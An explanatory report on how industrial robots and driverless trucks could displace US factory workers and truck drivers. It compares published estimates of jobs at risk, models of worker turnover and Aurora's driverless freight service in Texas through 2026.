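# Factory robots, self-driving trucks and displaced workers in the United States: jobs at risk, what happened to earlier workers, and the policy responses

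## Who works in factories and trucks, and how machines can replace them

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people did before. The American debate about manual jobs focuses mainly on industrial robots and driverless trucks. Industrial robots are reprogrammable arms and similar devices that weld, paint or move parts without an operator steering them. American factories have used them since the early 1960s. Driverless trucks began carrying commercial freight in Texas in 2025. Engineers class them as Level 4, which means that they drive themselves with no human on board, but only on approved routes and in approved conditions.

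Robots and driverless trucks take over only some of the tasks in a job at first. Factory robots suit repetitive motions at a fixed station, and people still load them, repair them and check their output. Driverless trucks suit long stretches of highway. Under the transfer-hub model, they run between depots beside the highway while human drivers handle the city stretches at each end. Drivers also inspect the vehicle, secure the cargo and keep records, which steering software does not do. The number of people who could lose work therefore depends on how their jobs divide into tasks and on which workers are counted.

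### Factory workers

In government statistics, "factory worker" can mean someone in a production occupation, who runs machines or assembles goods, or anyone employed by a manufacturer, including its accountants and engineers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics table *Employment by major occupational group* puts production occupations at 9.0 million jobs in 2024, but that count includes some bakers and water treatment plant operators. Robots are most likely to affect people who do production work for manufacturers.

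Factory pay is above or below the national median depending on who is counted. In 2024 the median wage was $51,670 across manufacturing, $45,960 in production occupations and $49,500 for all workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau's May 2025 medians were $46,990 for production occupations and $50,980 for all workers. Meat, poultry and fish processing workers earned $39,190, assemblers $45,450, and machinists and tool and die makers $59,620. Welders earned $53,750, and welding is among the tasks industrial robots do best, so robots threaten more than the worst-paid factory jobs. Welders and assemblers usually need a high school diploma, and meat processing requires no credential.

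In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that production jobs will fall by 0.4 percent between 2025 and 2035, while total employment grows by 3.5 percent. It attributes the decline to the spread of automated machinery. A year earlier, it projected a ten-year decline of 1.1 percent, or about 99,600 jobs. The new projections have manufacturing as an industry gaining 72,100 jobs, a rise of 0.6 percent.

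The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines* projects that by 2035 sewing machine operators will lose 15.1 percent of their jobs, operators of metal and plastic presses and cutting machines 10.5 percent, operators of computer-controlled machine tools 9.4 percent, and production helpers 8.2 percent. These losses total about 65,000 jobs. The projected fall across all production jobs is only 0.4 percent, or about 36,000 of some 9 million, so other production jobs must be growing. The job of operating computer-controlled machine tools itself exists because of an earlier round of automation.

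### Truck drivers

Heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers earn more than most manual workers. Their median pay was $58,640 in May 2025, 15 percent above the national median, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. New drivers usually have a high school diploma, then attend a truck driving school and get a commercial driver's license. The bureau's *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers* lists no requirement for experience in a related job.

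Few jobs that are as quick to enter as heavy-truck driving pay as well, which is a large part of why people worry about driverless trucks. Delivery drivers earned $43,950 in May 2025, and operators of forklifts and similar equipment earned $46,670. A heavy-truck driver who switched to delivery driving at the median wage would lose about a quarter of their pay.

The United States had 2.2 million heavy-truck driving jobs in 2023, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the most job growth* projected 4.6 percent growth by 2033. The newest projections, for 2025 to 2035, show the wider group of transportation and material moving jobs growing by 4.3 percent, and heavy-truck drivers are not among the 30 occupations with the largest projected declines.

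News stories about self-driving trucks often use a much larger number, 3.5 million truckers. The American Trucking Associations (2026), the industry's lobby group, uses 3.6 million. Adding the 2.2 million heavy-truck drivers to the 1.1 million light-truck drivers, who mostly deliver parcels and small shipments around a town, gives a total of about that size. Another common source, FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), a data series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes, shows 2.8 million full-time "driver/sales workers and truck drivers" in 2025. That figure also combines different kinds of driver, and it leaves out the self-employed.

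Most of the 2.2 million heavy-truck drivers are not long-haul truckers. The occupation also includes people who drive dump trucks and cement mixers. Only 900,880 heavy-truck drivers, about two in five, worked for trucking companies in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The rest work for themselves or for firms that run their own trucks, such as wholesalers, builders and manufacturers. The 900,880 is not a count of long-haul drivers, since some trucking companies run local routes and some retailers send their own trucks across several states.

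The Bureau of Labor Statistics calls most tractor-trailer drivers long-haul drivers, but only some truck drivers drive tractor-trailers. The Bureau also counts anyone on intercity routes as long-haul, whereas researchers often reserve the term for trips of more than 150 miles. The stricter definition matters because long highway trips are the kind the first driverless trucks can make, and estimates of trucking jobs at risk generally start from that smaller group of drivers.

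### Age and union membership

The median American worker was 42.2 years old in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age*. Factory production workers are close to that age, and truck drivers are on the whole a few years older, partly because federal rules generally bar people under 21 from driving heavy trucks across state lines. A driver who loses a job at 58 has few working years left to make up for the time and money that retraining takes.

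Unions are weaker in factories and trucking than their reputation suggests. *Union Membership Rate in U.S. Held Steady in 2025*, a summary of federal figures on the legal news site JD Supra, gives a rate of 7.7 percent for manufacturing, compared with 5.9 percent for the private sector as a whole. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found a rate of 14.3 percent in transportation and utilities, but that sector includes airlines, railroads and power companies, so the figure is a poor guide to truck drivers. Where unions exist, they can bargain over how and when employers introduce machines. Union members also earn more, with median weekly pay of $1,404 in 2025 against $1,174 for nonmembers, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) warns that this comparison ignores many other differences between the two groups.

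### Exposure, displacement, net job loss and unemployment

Arguments about automation often slide between four different quantities.

Exposure is the share of a job's tasks, or of an occupation's workers, that a machine could take over. It describes what is technically possible and does not predict layoffs. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics began publishing exposure categories for artificial intelligence, which separate theoretical from observed exposure. Theoretical exposure can be much higher, because a machine that can do a task may cost too much, break down too often, or need a permit.

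Displaced workers lose their jobs through no fault of their own, because the work has moved, ended or been taken over by a machine. The official definition covers adults who lost a job because a plant closed or moved, there was not enough work, or the employer abolished the position, but it does not list automation as a reason. A welder whose plant bought robots and a welder whose plant lost its orders to a foreign competitor can be counted in the same category, so government surveys of displaced workers cannot by themselves show how many people lost jobs to automation.

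Net job loss is the fall in the total number of jobs in an occupation. It can happen without displacing anyone if employers don't replace people who quit or retire. Production occupations have more than enough turnover for this. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects them to have about 867,700 openings a year, largely to replace people who leave, which is more than twenty times the net decline it projects for the whole decade. Workers can also be displaced without any net job loss. If one plant closes and another of the same size opens three states away, several hundred people may lose their jobs even though the total number of jobs in the occupation stays the same.

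Unemployment in the whole economy depends on total spending, interest rates and how quickly people move between jobs, and it can stay low even while an occupation disappears.

Federal occupational projections cannot settle whether automation will cause mass unemployment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes full employment in the final year of its projections, so any fall in one occupation has to come with work somewhere else. It also assumes that technology will progress at about its historical pace, and acknowledges that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress becomes much faster. The projected growth in truck driving shows roughly what would happen if trucking changed as slowly as it has in the past, so it is weak evidence that driverless trucks will not displace drivers.

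The agency has reason to be cautious, because technology has historically changed occupations gradually. Employers need time to work out how to use a new machine, and the mix of tasks in a job often changes without changing the number of jobs.

### Three effects on the number of jobs

Economists analyze automation in terms of three effects, whose usual names come from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. The displacement effect occurs when machines take over workers' tasks, so the same output needs fewer people, although a firm can automate a task without dismissing anyone. The productivity effect occurs when automation lowers costs and prices, so customers buy more and the firm hires people for the tasks that machines still can't do. Customers also have money left over to spend on other things, which creates jobs in other industries. The reinstatement effect occurs when new tasks appear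 that people do better than machines, such as programming and repairing the robots.

A small example shows how much depends on their relative size. All of its numbers are invented. A factory employs 400 people making metal brackets, and robots take over the work of 100 of them, so that the old output now needs 300 people. The factory cuts its price by 10 percent. If output then grows by a fraction *g*, the factory needs 300 × *g* extra workers, and if the robots also create *n* jobs in new tasks, the net change in jobs is:

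−100 + 300*g* + *n*

| Invented case | Jobs automated | Growth in output | Jobs from extra output | Jobs in new tasks | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers barely respond | −100 | 2% | +6 | +4 | −90 |
| Customers buy a good deal more | −100 | 20% | +60 | +15 | −25 |
| Sales take off | −100 | 30% | +90 | +25 | +15 |

The robots are equally capable in every row, and 100 of the 400 jobs are exposed in each, so most of the difference comes from how much more customers buy. Without any new tasks, output would have to grow by a third for the factory to get back to 400 workers. A 10 percent price cut would achieve that only if buyers responded very strongly, which is more likely for a new product that many people could not afford before than for one that everybody already has. Demand matters in trucking too, since cheaper highway freight would mean more freight, and perhaps more work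 for the drivers who take it the last few miles.

The table leaves out the jobs that customers create by spending their savings elsewhere. There may be many of these jobs, but they are in other firms and often in other towns.

The net change in jobs also doesn't show what happens to individual workers. If sales rise sharply and the factory grows to 415 people, all 100 welders may still have lost their jobs, because the robots arrived two years before the extra orders or because the factory hired technicians from a community college to maintain the machines. If sales barely rise and the factory permanently loses 90 jobs, it might not have to lay anyone off. If one in ten of its 400 workers normally leaves each year, it could bring the robots in slowly and cut the 90 jobs in a little over two years by not replacing people who leave. Workers could therefore be harmed less in the second case,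 even though the factory ends up with fewer jobs.

To judge how a robot or driverless truck affects workers, we need to know how many people lose work, how long they go without a job, and what their next job pays.

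## How many truck drivers self-driving trucks could replace

Published estimates of the American jobs that self-driving vehicles could eliminate range from 294,000 to at least 4 million, partly because forecasters count different groups of drivers. The highest estimates include people who drive any vehicle for a living. The lowest include only truckers who spend most of their time on the highway, and sometimes only those who work for large companies.

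### Estimates in the millions

In 2017 the Center for Global Policy Solutions, a research group, predicted in *Stick Shift* that a rapid switch to automated vehicles would cost at least 4 million jobs. Forecasts this large cover driving jobs of every kind, as Waschik, Taylor and colleagues (2021) note in *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Driving Systems in Long-Haul Trucking*, a study for the US Department of Transportation. A Commerce Department report, also from 2017, shows who these drivers are. Steve Viscelli's *Driverless?* (2018) lists its figures:

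| Occupation | Workers |
|---|---|
| Heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers | 1,678,280 |
| Light truck and delivery drivers | 826,510 |
| School and special-client bus drivers | 505,230 |
| Driver/sales workers, such as pizza deliverers | 417,470 |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 180,750 |
| Transit and intercity bus drivers | 168,140 |
| Ambulance drivers and attendants | 19,730 |
| Total | 3,796,110 |

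Fewer than half of these people drive heavy trucks. Even if they all lost their jobs, the total would be under 4 million, so *Stick Shift* must have used a wider count or included some jobs outside driving.

Groshen, Helper and colleagues reached lower figures in *Preparing U.S. Workers and Employers for an Autonomous Vehicle Future* (2018). After consulting industry experts and simulating several speeds of adoption, they estimated that automated vehicles could eliminate 1.3 to 2.3 million jobs over thirty years. They expected the unemployment rate to rise by only about 0.1 percentage points for several years, because the losses would come slowly. With full automation, they thought 60 to 65 percent of heavy-truck driving jobs would disappear. That is at least twice the share of heavy-truck drivers who work long-haul on any of the counts described below, so it makes sense only if trucks can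 also drive themselves in cities.

In *Automated Trucking* (2019), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, counted nearly 1.9 million heavy-truck drivers, including about 150,000 who were self-employed. Technology developers interviewed by GAO expected trucks to drive themselves on the highway with nobody aboard, which would reduce the number of long-haul drivers and possibly their wages. Groups representing drivers, also interviewed, expected every truck to keep an operator for difficult driving and other tasks, so the number of jobs would change much less. Trucks with nobody aboard have since begun carrying freight in Texas, so the developers were right that this is possible, at least on some routes.

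### How researchers arrived at the lower estimates

Viscelli, a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania, interviewed engineers, trucking firms and drivers. He concluded that driverless trucks were most likely to spread through the transfer-hub model. He then looked for the parts of the industry where drivers cover long stretches of highway and do little besides driving, and where firms are large enough to buy the new trucks.

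Truckload carriers, which fill a whole trailer for one customer, fit this description best. Highway drivers for less-than-truckload carriers, which combine several customers' freight at their own terminals, and for parcel companies such as UPS came next.

No dataset counts drivers by type of freight, so Viscelli estimated their numbers from revenue. Five companies that haul almost only dry van freight (goods in ordinary enclosed trailers) earned about $1.5 billion in 2016 with 8,619 drivers, or roughly $174,000 per driver. The 86 largest dry van carriers earned $30.5 billion, or about 175,000 drivers at the same revenue per driver. He repeated the calculation for refrigerated trucks and for less-than-truckload carriers, where he assumed that 40 percent of 127,000 drivers work on the highway between terminals. For parcel companies he counted tractors instead, about 23,000 at UPS and 9,000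 at FedEx.

| Type of freight | Revenue of large carriers | Revenue per driver | Jobs at risk | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truckload, dry van | $30.5 billion | $174,000 | 175,000 | $46,641 |
| Truckload, refrigerated | $7.6 billion | $209,000 | 36,000 | $53,690 |
| Less-than-truckload, between terminals | $33.7 billion | $266,000 | 51,000 | $69,208 |
| Parcel, between terminals | not used | not used | 32,000 | $59,660 |
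| Total | | | 294,000 | |

Pay figures from 2014 to 2017 show that the jobs at risk include some of the best in trucking. About 83,000 of the 294,000 are less-than-truckload and parcel jobs, where unions are strong and drivers often stay for a whole career.

The total is approximate. Viscelli left one large dry van carrier, Heartland Express, out of the revenue calculation because its reported figures looked wrong. Including it would lower revenue per driver to about $153,000 and add roughly 25,000 jobs to the estimate. The 40 percent figure for less-than-truckload drivers is a judgment based on conversations with people in the industry, who described firms ranging from 20 to 45 percent. Applying that range to all 127,000 of these drivers gives 25,000 to 57,000 jobs.

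The effect on small trucking companies is a larger uncertainty. Viscelli counted drivers only at large carriers because small ones would struggle to pay for driverless trucks. But they would still have to compete with companies that use driverless trucks, and Viscelli expected some small carriers to cut wages or go out of business. The 294,000 doesn't include drivers who would lose work as a result.

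In *Truck-Driving Jobs* (2020), Maury Gittleman and Kristen Monaco, economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, gave three reasons to doubt forecasts of millions of lost jobs: people misread the federal occupation categories, truckers do much more than drive, and the limits of the technology and the rules on trucking make some kinds of work hard to automate. A sensor can detect an unbalanced load or a soft tire, for example, but someone still has to fix it. Land Line's *Research undermines panic of automation displacing trucking jobs* cites Gittleman and Monaco's evidence that more than 80 percent of tractor-trailer jobs require medium or heavy strength.

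Gittleman and Monaco used the federal Vehicle Inventory and Use Survey of 2002, which recorded how far from home trucks usually operated, to estimate how many drivers work long-haul. They put the upper bound on job losses at about 400,000. In *Automation Isn't About to Make Truckers Obsolete* (2019), an article for general readers, they still called the risk of job loss "very real."

The same survey can yield a higher number. Taylor and Waschik (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of Automation in Long-Haul Trucking Using USAGE-Hwy*, counted tractor-trailers that ranged more than 200 miles. These made up 18.6 of the 36.1 percentage points of heavy trucks that belonged to trucking companies, or 51.5 percent. Among trucks belonging to other firms, such as retailers and manufacturers, they made up 5.2 of 64 points, or 8.1 percent. Taylor and Waschik applied each share to the matching group of drivers:

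895,670 × 51.5% + 956,780 × 8.1% ≈ 539,000 long-haul drivers

Applying the overall share of long-range tractor-trailers to all drivers gives a much lower figure. These trucks were 23.8 percent of all heavy trucks in the survey, and 23.8 percent of the 1.7 million drivers in 2016 is about 405,000, close to Gittleman and Monaco's upper bound. Taylor and Waschik's larger workforce of 1.85 million would give about 441,000. The remaining gap of almost 100,000 arises because trucking companies owned 36 percent of the heavy trucks but employed 48 percent of the drivers, so a calculation from trucks alone gives too little weight to those companies and therefore to long-haul work.

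| Estimate | Jobs at risk | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Global Policy Solutions | At least 4 million | Automation quickly reaches all kinds of driving |
| Groshen and colleagues | 1.3 to 2.3 million over thirty years | Vehicles eventually drive themselves in cities as well |
| Taylor and Waschik | About 539,000 | Highway work only, with separate shares for trucking companies and other firms |
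| Gittleman and Monaco | Up to about 400,000 | Highway work only, with the number of drivers taken from a survey of trucks |
| Viscelli | 294,000 | Highway work only, and only at large carriers |

Newer publications mostly reuse these numbers. Torc's *Potential Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks* (2025), a fact sheet from a developer of self-driving trucks, gives about 400,000 long-haul drivers out of 3.3 million truck drivers. That is 12 percent of all truck drivers, but about 18 percent of the 2.2 million who drive heavy trucks. Using the inflated count of truck drivers makes job losses look enormous in some news stories, but it makes the share of drivers at risk look small in industry material.

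### Counting hours instead of jobs

Nobody knows exactly how many long-haul drivers there are, so Mohan and Vaishnav (2022) measured the share of these drivers' work that driverless trucks could do. They counted the work in operator-hours, the hours of a driver's time needed to move a shipment, including required rest on the road.

They used the federal Commodity Flow Survey of 2017, a sample of 5.9 million shipments from about 60,000 businesses. They kept only shipments that traveled more than 150 miles entirely by truck, which left nearly 1.5 million. For each one, they looked up a likely route on Google Maps. They counted stretches where traffic averages at least 50 mph as highway and slower stretches as city or suburban driving. They assumed that half of the slow driving comes at the start of the trip and half at the end.

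Federal rules allow a trucker 11 hours of driving and then require 10 hours of rest. Mohan and Vaishnav counted the operator-hours of a highway leg as its driving time plus 10 hours for each rest the driver has to take on the way. They then weighted the trips to represent all American long-haul freight and added up the hours.

If a truck averages 60 mph on the highway, a 600-mile highway run takes 10 hours. Adding an hour of city driving, half an hour at each end, brings the trip to 11 hours, which a driver can finish in one shift. Highway driving then accounts for 10 of the 11 operator-hours, or 91 percent.

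A 1,000-mile run takes 16.7 hours of highway driving. On the first day, the driver spends half an hour in the city and 10.5 hours on the highway, then has to rest with 6.2 hours of highway driving left. Counting the 10-hour rest as highway time, the highway portion takes 26.7 of the trip's 27.7 hours, or 96 percent.

| Highway miles | Highway driving | Required rest | City driving | Total operator-hours | Highway share |
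|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.3 | 0 | 1 | 4.3 | 77% |
| 300 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 83% |
| 600 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 16.7 | 10 | 1 | 27.7 | 96% |

Even without the required rest, 94 percent of the hours on the 1,000-mile trip would be highway hours. The rest rule has a larger effect on the national total, because it adds many hours to long trips and so gives them more weight in the average.

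Mohan and Vaishnav calculated the effect of driverless trucks in four stages, each adding to the one before:

| Where driverless trucks operate | Long-haul operator-hours affected |
|---|---|
| Southern Sun Belt states only | 10% |
| Also all other states, from April to September | Over half |
| Also all trips of more than 500 miles, year-round | A further 33 percentage points |
| All highway driving, everywhere and year-round | 94% |

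The biggest increase comes when the trucks leave the Sun Belt, even if they still stop for the winter. The resulting share is about what simple arithmetic would predict, since half of the 94 percent is 47 and winter freight in the Sun Belt adds about 5 more. Whether driverless trucks can drive in snow and ice therefore matters far more to the number of jobs at risk than small improvements in where they already run. SupplyChainBrain, a trade publication reporting on the study, quoted Vaishnav as saying that the change was already happening "but in a fairly limited way." The driverless routes that opened in Texas in 2025 belong to the Sun Belt stage.

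To convert hours into jobs, Mohan and Vaishnav multiplied their shares by other researchers' counts of long-haul drivers, which range from about 300,000 to 550,000. Their estimates run from 30,000 to more than 500,000 jobs. The lowest combines Sun Belt routes with the smallest driver count, and the highest combines nationwide operation with the largest.

The study describes what driverless trucks could do but gives no date. It also assumes that companies will automate every highway leg the trucks can handle, including fairly short ones where swapping trailers at a hub might not be worthwhile. Mohan and Vaishnav's accompanying interviews give some support to the idea that trucks could drive themselves on highways. The truck drivers saw no major barrier apart from bad weather, missing lane markings and lost satellite signals. But there were only five drivers, some of them chosen because they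 had podcasts or YouTube channels about trucking.

### Whether local driving can make up the loss

Developers argue that automation will move truckers into better jobs closer to home. Torc says the country will need more drivers on local routes, which would let them go home every day, and that autonomous trucking will create jobs for hub operators, remote assistants, technicians and inspectors. The company also cites the American Trucking Associations' projection of a shortage of 160,000 drivers by 2030.

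Self-driving trucks could add local driving jobs by increasing the amount of freight that moves by truck. Drivers' pay makes up about 40 percent of the cost of trucking, and a truck with one driver is idle more than 60 percent of the time because the driver has to rest. A driverless truck saves the wages and can keep moving. Cheaper and faster trucking should attract freight from railroads and increase shipping overall, and each additional load needs a human driver for the local routes at both ends.

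Mohan and Vaishnav tested whether freight growth could create enough city driving to replace the lost long-haul work. They classify only about 6 of every 100 long-haul operator-hours today as city hours. If freight grew by half, those 6 hours would become 9, and drivers would still lose about 91. Their own calculation puts the loss at 89 percent, compared with 94 percent without the growth. Freight would have to reach about 17 times its present volume for city driving alone to replace all of the lost hours. Taylor and Waschik, who modeled the shift from rail to road, expected trucking companies' output to rise by only about 8 percent by 2050, even though rail output fell by about 10 percent.

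This test probably understates the work left for people, because operator-hours cover driving and rest but not waiting at a loading dock, handling paperwork or coupling trailers. Viscelli describes a typical load with about nine hours of highway driving, and estimates that delivering it and collecting the next one could take six to eight hours. On those figures, highway driving is 53 to 60 percent of the driver's working time. The operator-hours method, with one hour of city driving, would put it at 90 percent. If 40 to 47 percent of the work is local, freight would need to grow to between 2.1 and 2.5 times its present volume to replace all the lost hours. That is still far more than expected, but much less than 17 times.

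Viscelli thought that automation and online shopping together could create more driving jobs than automation eliminates. He projected more than 100,000 jobs moving trailers to and from hubs, along with strong growth in parcel delivery. His estimate is not directly comparable with Mohan and Vaishnav's, since he included people who deliver packages to the door and they considered only the local ends of long-haul trips. Much of the growth in parcel delivery would happen without driverless trucks because people are ordering more goods online anyway, so counting those jobs as a benefit of automation overstates how good it is for truckers.

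The new jobs may also be worse. Viscelli expected hub drivers to face conditions like those of seaport drivers, who often had long unpaid waits and, in his figures, earned an average of about $29,000 as contractors or $35,000 as employees. Delivery drivers earned about $36,000, roughly half the pay of a less-than-truckload highway driver. He blamed weak labor protections for these conditions and argued that better policy could change them.

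SupplyChainBrain is more optimistic, reporting that short-haul routes pay better than long-haul work, where drivers make around $47,000 and spend about 300 days a year on the road. Both accounts can be right. A local tractor-trailer driver at an established company may earn more than a new long-haul driver, while a contractor who moves containers or a van driver who delivers parcels will probably earn less. Whether a displaced long-haul driver would earn more or less therefore depends on which of these jobs they could get.

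Pay by the mile is another obstacle. Many truckload drivers earn little or nothing while they wait, so a day of short trips with a wait at the end of each can pay less per hour than a day on the highway. Almost all the drivers Mohan and Vaishnav interviewed found short-haul work unattractive for this reason. The hubs would also mostly be on the edges of cities, while around 40 percent of older truckers come from rural areas. A trucker who lives in a small town and leaves for weeks at a time might have to move to take a job that would let them sleep at home.

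Highway automation would also affect people who do not drive. Truck stops employ about 70,000 people, and Mohan and Vaishnav thought new jobs at hubs might replace a similar number of hours, though not necessarily for the same workers.

### Whether turnover can absorb the loss

Trucking could also lose jobs without many layoffs. Waschik and colleagues tested this with a model of the whole US economy in which prices and wages adjust as industries grow and shrink. Boing Boing's *Vast majority of truck-driving jobs are not under threat from automation* (2019) quotes Gittleman and Monaco calling for this kind of analysis.

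The model starts with about 559,000 long-haul drivers. The modelers assumed that companies gradually begin to buy driverless trucks and replace their fleets about every nine years. They also assumed that machines can take over at most 81.4 percent of long-haul work, because some loads, such as hazardous materials, would still need drivers. Ten years after the technology goes on sale, 75 percent of new trucks are driverless in the fast scenario, 48 percent in the medium one and 19 percent in the slow one.

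They then calculated how many drivers companies would hire each year. They assumed that 10.5 percent of drivers leave the occupation annually, because they retire or find other work:

new hires = this year's drivers − last year's drivers + 10.5% × last year's drivers

Without automation, the number of long-haul drivers would grow from 559,027 to 569,370 in the first year, and 58,698 drivers would leave. Companies would therefore hire 69,041. If automation shrinks the workforce, companies hire fewer people, and they have to lay off drivers only if employment falls by more than 10.5 percent in a year.

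No drivers are laid off in the slow and medium scenarios. In the fast one, layoffs begin after the ninth year and continue for five years, peaking in the eleventh year at about 11,000, or 1.7 percent of the long-haul drivers there would have been without automation. Since that is the peak, total layoffs in the model are below 55,000. Employment at trucking companies still falls by 20 to 25 percent over thirty years. Nationwide employment is on average 26,400 to 35,100 jobs higher than it would have been without automation, because cheaper freight raises investment and output elsewhere.

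This is compatible with Viscelli's estimate, because he counted jobs that would disappear, while the modelers mainly asked how many people would have to be laid off. Supply Chain Digest describes his 294,000 as a loss over the next 25 years, which averages about 12,000 jobs a year. In the federal model, more than four times that many long-haul drivers leave the occupation each year.

The annual exit rate of 10.5 percent is plausible. Torc cites a federal projection of more than 240,000 openings a year for heavy-truck drivers, about 11 percent of the occupation. Nearly all of those openings come from people leaving, because the occupation was projected to grow by only about 10,000 jobs a year. Much higher turnover figures, such as the 94 percent GAO reports for large truckload fleets in early 2018, include drivers who move to another trucking company. Those moves don't reduce the number of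 truckers, so they can't offset job losses.

The argument is weakest for less-than-truckload carriers. Their turnover was 10 percent in GAO's figures, which include drivers who changed employers, so the share who left trucking altogether must have been lower. Viscelli placed these well-paid career jobs among those at risk.

Suppose that 50,000 drivers hold such jobs and companies eliminate 10 percent of the jobs in a year. If 10.5 percent of the drivers leave anyway, companies don't have to lay anyone off. If only 5 percent leave, 2,500 drivers lose their jobs, and many of them would be older people who expected to retire as truckers. The number of layoffs therefore depends on the exit rate in these particular jobs, which a single national rate doesn't show.

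The model also doesn't distinguish between reasons for leaving. If driverless trucks push down wages on the routes they serve, some drivers will quit, and the model would count them as ordinary turnover even though automation drove them out. Even without layoffs, there would be fewer jobs for new drivers. Without automation, companies would be hiring more than 110,000 long-haul drivers a year by the thirtieth year. With nearly full adoption, they would hire about 20,000, so some 90,000 people a year would have to find another way to earn a similar wage without a college degree.

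Taylor and Waschik conclude that drivers who lose their jobs should always be able to find short-haul work. At the same 10.5 percent exit rate, about 138,000 short-haul jobs open up each year, compared with at most 10,000 layoffs in their version of the model. These figures show that there are enough similar jobs, but not that the pay or location would suit displaced drivers. Those drivers would also compete with other applicants, including some people who would otherwise have gone into long-haul trucking.

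The gain in national employment also deserves some caution. The model takes the number of people who want work as given, and wages adjust until nearly all of them have jobs. Like the Bureau of Labor Statistics projections, which assume full employment, the model can show little lasting unemployment.

The layoff estimate may be too high because Waschik and colleagues left out any increase in short-haul driving, which they did not have enough information to estimate. New local jobs would give displaced drivers more job options.

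Department of Transportation researchers presented the same figures again in October 2025, in *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Long-Haul Trucking* (2025), and warned that their understanding of the technology was five to six years old. Some of the data were older, including the 2002 truck survey behind the count of long-haul drivers. The researchers also noted that the price of lidar, the laser sensors that many self-driving vehicles use, had fallen from $75,000 in 2015 to as little as $500 for passenger cars. Their model assumed that automation would add $100,000 to the price of a truck at first and at least $50,000 later. If the equipment for trucks becomes cheaper than that, companies have more reason to buy automated trucks quickly, and in the model, fast adoption leads to layoffs.

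The model starts in the year driverless trucks become commercially available. If that was 2025, when Aurora began driverless runs between Dallas and Houston, the layoffs in the fast scenario would occur between about 2034 and 2038.

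## Driverless freight in Texas

In April 2025 Aurora Innovation, a self-driving vehicle company based in Pittsburgh, began carrying freight for paying customers between Dallas and Houston in trucks that drove themselves. It was the first company to run heavy trucks this way as a regular service on American highways, so its record is the first real test of the forecasts. The test is still small, with 25 trucks in operation fifteen months after the launch.

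### Observers in the cab

Aurora's first trips had nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks PACCAR, which built the trucks, asked Aurora to put a person there because the vehicles contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed and kept an observer in the cab for more than a year. Its executives told investors that the observer "does not operate" the truck and has no responsibility to do so, according to MarketBeat, a financial news site.

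Software did all the driving on these trips, so Aurora could fairly call them driverless. But a paid worker still rode in the cab, so the trucks saved no labor and could not yet replace anyone.

That changed in July 2026, when Aurora launched its second-generation equipment on trucks made by International. Aurora (2026) reported that these trucks run without a person behind the wheel. The company designed the equipment to last a million miles and expects it to cost half as much as the previous version.

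### Routes, weather and miles

The second route, 600 miles from Fort Worth to El Paso, opened in October 2025. Trucking Dive (2025) reported that Aurora chose it partly because carriers have trouble staffing it and a single driver struggles to finish it in a day. Aurora approves each direction separately, so trucks were running driverless to El Paso while the company was still testing the return trip.

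Aurora's network had 10 routes by February 2026. Its *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports 12, although trucks between Dallas and Oklahoma City still had a human supervisor. Aurora approved driverless trips between Dallas and Laredo after only six weeks of supervised runs. At that pace, the supply of trucks limits growth more than route approval does.

The trucks can drive at night and in rain, fog and heavy wind, and in spring 2026 Aurora was preparing them for harder rain and complicated construction zones. Its expansion plans for the year covered only the Sun Belt, where snow and ice are rare. Deployment in the Sun Belt is the first of Mohan and Vaishnav's four stages and would affect about 10 percent of long-haul operator-hours. Adding California could extend the network to the Pacific. Lockridge's *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge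 Rules* (2026) reports that the state has begun to permit testing of heavy driverless trucks, though the Teamsters union is suing over the rules.

| Date | Total driverless miles |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Over 100,000 |
| January 2026 | 250,000 |
| April 2026 | Over 370,000 |
| June 2026 | 440,000 |

The last figure comes from *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026), and the others come from Aurora. All the driverless miles up to June 2026 equal one year of driving by four or five long-haul drivers, if each drives 100,000 miles a year.

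Aurora added about 50,000 driverless miles a month between October and January, and about 35,000 to 40,000 a month after that, when it was running a smaller fleet while it waited for new trucks. Only about 7 percent of the 5.3 million commercial miles it had logged by the end of April 2026 were driverless. The rest had a human operator on board.

### The target of 200 trucks

Aurora has said since early 2026 that it will end the year with more than 200 driverless trucks, which, according to MarketBeat, means trucks with no observer. It planned to launch trucks without observers in the second quarter and did so on July 22, three weeks late.

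In late July, Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, gave the most recent fleet count of 25 trucks, including "a handful" of the new ones, and expected 20 to 25 new trucks by the end of September (Transport Topics, *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work*, 2026). Reaching 200 from there would take about 60 more trucks a month for the rest of the year. Roush, which installs Aurora's equipment, expected to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year, or about 83 a month, in October, which would be enough if it met that date. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) gave the end of the year as the date for the same rate, which would leave much less time to reach 200.

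Aurora published its third-quarter results on October 28. *Analysts’ Recent Ratings Changes for Aurora Innovation (AUR)* (Wilder, 2026) gives revenue of $3.00 million, three times the figure a year earlier. Aurora says that 200 trucks would bring in about $80 million a year, or $400,000 each. At that rate, $3 million a quarter is what 30 fully used trucks would bring in. The driverless fleet could have been larger or smaller, since new trucks take time to fill and some revenue comes from trips with a human operator.

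Aurora had revenue of about $6 million in the first nine months, so it needed $8 to $10 million in the last three to meet its full-year forecast of $14 to $16 million. A quarter with $8 million of revenue would require an average of 80 fully used trucks, while a fleet that grew steadily from 25 to 200 would average about 112. The revenue forecast is therefore consistent with the 200-truck target only if many of the trucks arrive late in the quarter or start with little freight. The third-quarter results don't rule out 200 trucks, but Aurora still had to add most of them.

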